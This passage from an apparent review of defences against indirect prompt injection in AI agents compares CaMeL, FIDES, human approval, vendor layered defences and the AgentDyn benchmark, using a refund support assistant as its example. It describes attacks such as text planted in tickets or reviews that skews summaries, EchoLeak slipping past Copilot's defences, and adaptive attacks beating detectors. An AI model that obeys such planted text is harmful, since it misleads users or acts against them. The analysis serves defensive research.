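| Code, then execute | Writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy checks its source |
| Context minimisation | Turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before answering | Plant text in the records that the query returns |

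Map-reduce would suit a weekly count of faulty kettles. Each ticket affects at most one vote, much as each passage does in the voting systems for document search. It would be a poor way to find out why the kettles fail, because yes-or-no answers leave out most of what the customers wrote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the patterns with ten case studies but don't measure how many tasks each pattern rules out. The main drawback is that a narrow assistant can't do some jobs at all.

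### Asking a person first

An assistant can also ask before it does anything risky, so that a refund, for example, doesn't happen until somebody approves it. The protection depends on how carefully people read the requests. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything, and points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

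Approvals also take time, which benchmark completion rates don't measure. At 20 seconds each, approving 300 refunds a day would take an employee an hour and 40 minutes. If the company required approval only when the amount came from a customer's text, and this happened with 5% of refunds, staff would spend five minutes a day on 15 requests. They would probably also read each request more carefully.

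CaMeL's policies can refer a doubtful tool call to the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that records of where data came from could make these human checks more effective. An employee who sees only "Approve refund?" has no reason to look at the order, but would have one if the request read "Refund £400? The amount comes from the customer's ticket."

Some decisions need a person, however good the software is. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent asked to investigate a bug report, where one of the steps for reproducing the bug is to download and run a script. Running the script is relevant to the task, but the script may be an attack, and human programmers also make the mistake of running malicious scripts.

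### False answers that trigger no action

Suppose a staff member asks for a summary of this week's kettle complaints, and a line in one ticket makes the reading model leave out a safety fault. CaMeL runs the program exactly as planned, but the summary is wrong. CaMeL's developers say they don't try to stop attacks of this kind. *CapLite* includes a travel task in which a planted review's only instruction is to include a certain sentence in the final answer. The system made no unauthorised changes, but the injection could still affect the answer.

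FIDES has the same gap. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the reading model produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require outgoing messages to use only trusted data, but then the support assistant could hardly mention what a customer had written.

The company could apply that stricter policy to a few important facts. Software could fill in the refund window only from a staff-written record, which would stop the assistant from repeating a ticket's claim that the window is two years. Doing this for every fact in a free-text answer is impractical. The Isle of Man guidance lists decisions based on false summaries among the possible harms, and says human review remains important, especially for high-impact decisions.

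### How Google and Microsoft combine layers

Google and Microsoft each use more than one design to protect their office assistants. In its July 2025 account, Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack. The probabilistic defences include instructions to the model, spotlighting, and a classifier called Prompt Shields. The deterministic defences include access controls on company files and the blocking of known ways to send data out, such as images loaded from untrusted addresses.

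The user has to catch whatever the other defenses miss. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft says it designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed. Its account doesn't include figures for how many attacks each layer stops or how many get through all of them.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a similar mix for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. The deterministic layer includes user confirmation, web address cleaning and policies on which tools an agent may use in sequence. In the support assistant, a tool policy could disable outgoing email once the assistant has opened a customer's ticket. When Google's engineers learn of a new attack, they can change these settings quickly, while retraining the classifiers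 and Gemini takes longer.

Google finds new attacks through its own testers, automated attackers, rewards for outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variants of each one and runs them against its products with a defence switched on and off. This is a sensible way to measure a layer's contribution, but Gavish doesn't publish the results. He says training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient at routine work, but he gives no rate for this either. The post's only percentage is a 75% boost to the generation of synthetic data, which doesn't measure how many attacks the defences stop.

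Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If a detector misses 30% of attacks and the model follows 5% of those that get through, 1.5% will succeed, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, since an injection written as an ordinary business note could get past both. A limit on the refunds a model can issue fails for other reasons, so adding one helps more than adding a second detector. Even so, the EchoLeak email got past a classifier and two deterministic defences in Microsoft's Copilot.

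### What official guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP also warns that attackers can use prompt injection against a model used as a guard. NIST, the US standards agency, describes indirect prompt injection as a security risk in its 2024 profile for generative AI.

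David C's advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre follows ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI systems. He tells developers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do, and to judge a design by that worst case. If the company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can always reword, and of products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

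He also recommends logging enough to notice an attack in progress, including failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a series of refunds refused under a strict policy could alert the support company before one succeeds, provided somebody reads the log.

### Guarantees or layers?

Willison argues that a defence against injection has to work every time. He writes that in security 99% "is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* makes the same point about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. The history of SQL injection supports his view, since developers stopped it by fixing the structure of each command, after better detection of malicious input had proved insufficient. Nasr and colleagues' results also support it, since their adaptive attacks defeated most of the detectors and trained models they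 tested.

Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents can't work under such strict designs. If an agent's plan relies on a billing service that has moved to a new address, the agent has to read the new documentation and change the plan. A coding assistant can't know which files it will need until it has read the error log. They accept that letting agents adapt in this way rules out a complete guarantee. They aim to make crude attacks fail and good ones take a lot of effort, while keeping the agent useful.

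One paper proposes strict limits on any model that makes a security decision, but doesn't test them. The model would see only a structured description of the proposed change, such as "replace the old billing address with this one", and not the web page that prompted it. This would give an attacker much less room to persuade the model.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for their side. All 60 tasks in the benchmark require the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-4o in percent. DRIFT, one of the systems tested, makes a plan from the user's request but can approve changes to it later.

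| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score is therefore uninformative, because an agent that does nothing would get the same score. Progent did badly because it often failed to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and in long tasks it blocked nearly all the useful ones.

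Li and colleagues chose tasks that CaMeL's design can't handle, whereas AgentDojo happens to favour CaMeL because only 6 of its 97 tasks need a change of plan. The loss of usefulness for a real company lies somewhere between the two and depends on its work. The table isn't evidence for probabilistic defences either, since spotlighting and Prompt Guard 2 let through more than a quarter of the attacks. In the RAISED results, training the model did better on the same benchmark, though only against fixed attacks.

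Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Even so, no improvement in the planning model will let it predict the contents of a log file it hasn't read. Stronger models also need CaMeL less against known attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every injection in their multi-agent test without CaMeL, so adding it reduced the number of tasks completed and prevented no attacks. They warn that this result may reflect the weakness of the benchmark's attacks.

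The two sides disagree less about an agent with a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they recommend building more limited ones. Refunds follow the same few steps every time, so the support company could run them under a CaMeL-style policy and lose little. Investigating an unusual fault takes improvisation, so an ordinary agent could handle it, with layered defences and no access to refunds or outgoing email.

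Willison adds that these designs don't help people who only use an assistant, because only its developers can rebuild it. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has attacked the strict designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors. Narisetty and colleagues have started this testing with Progent, and they think the most important attack to try next is one that reaches its goal using only actions the policy already allows.
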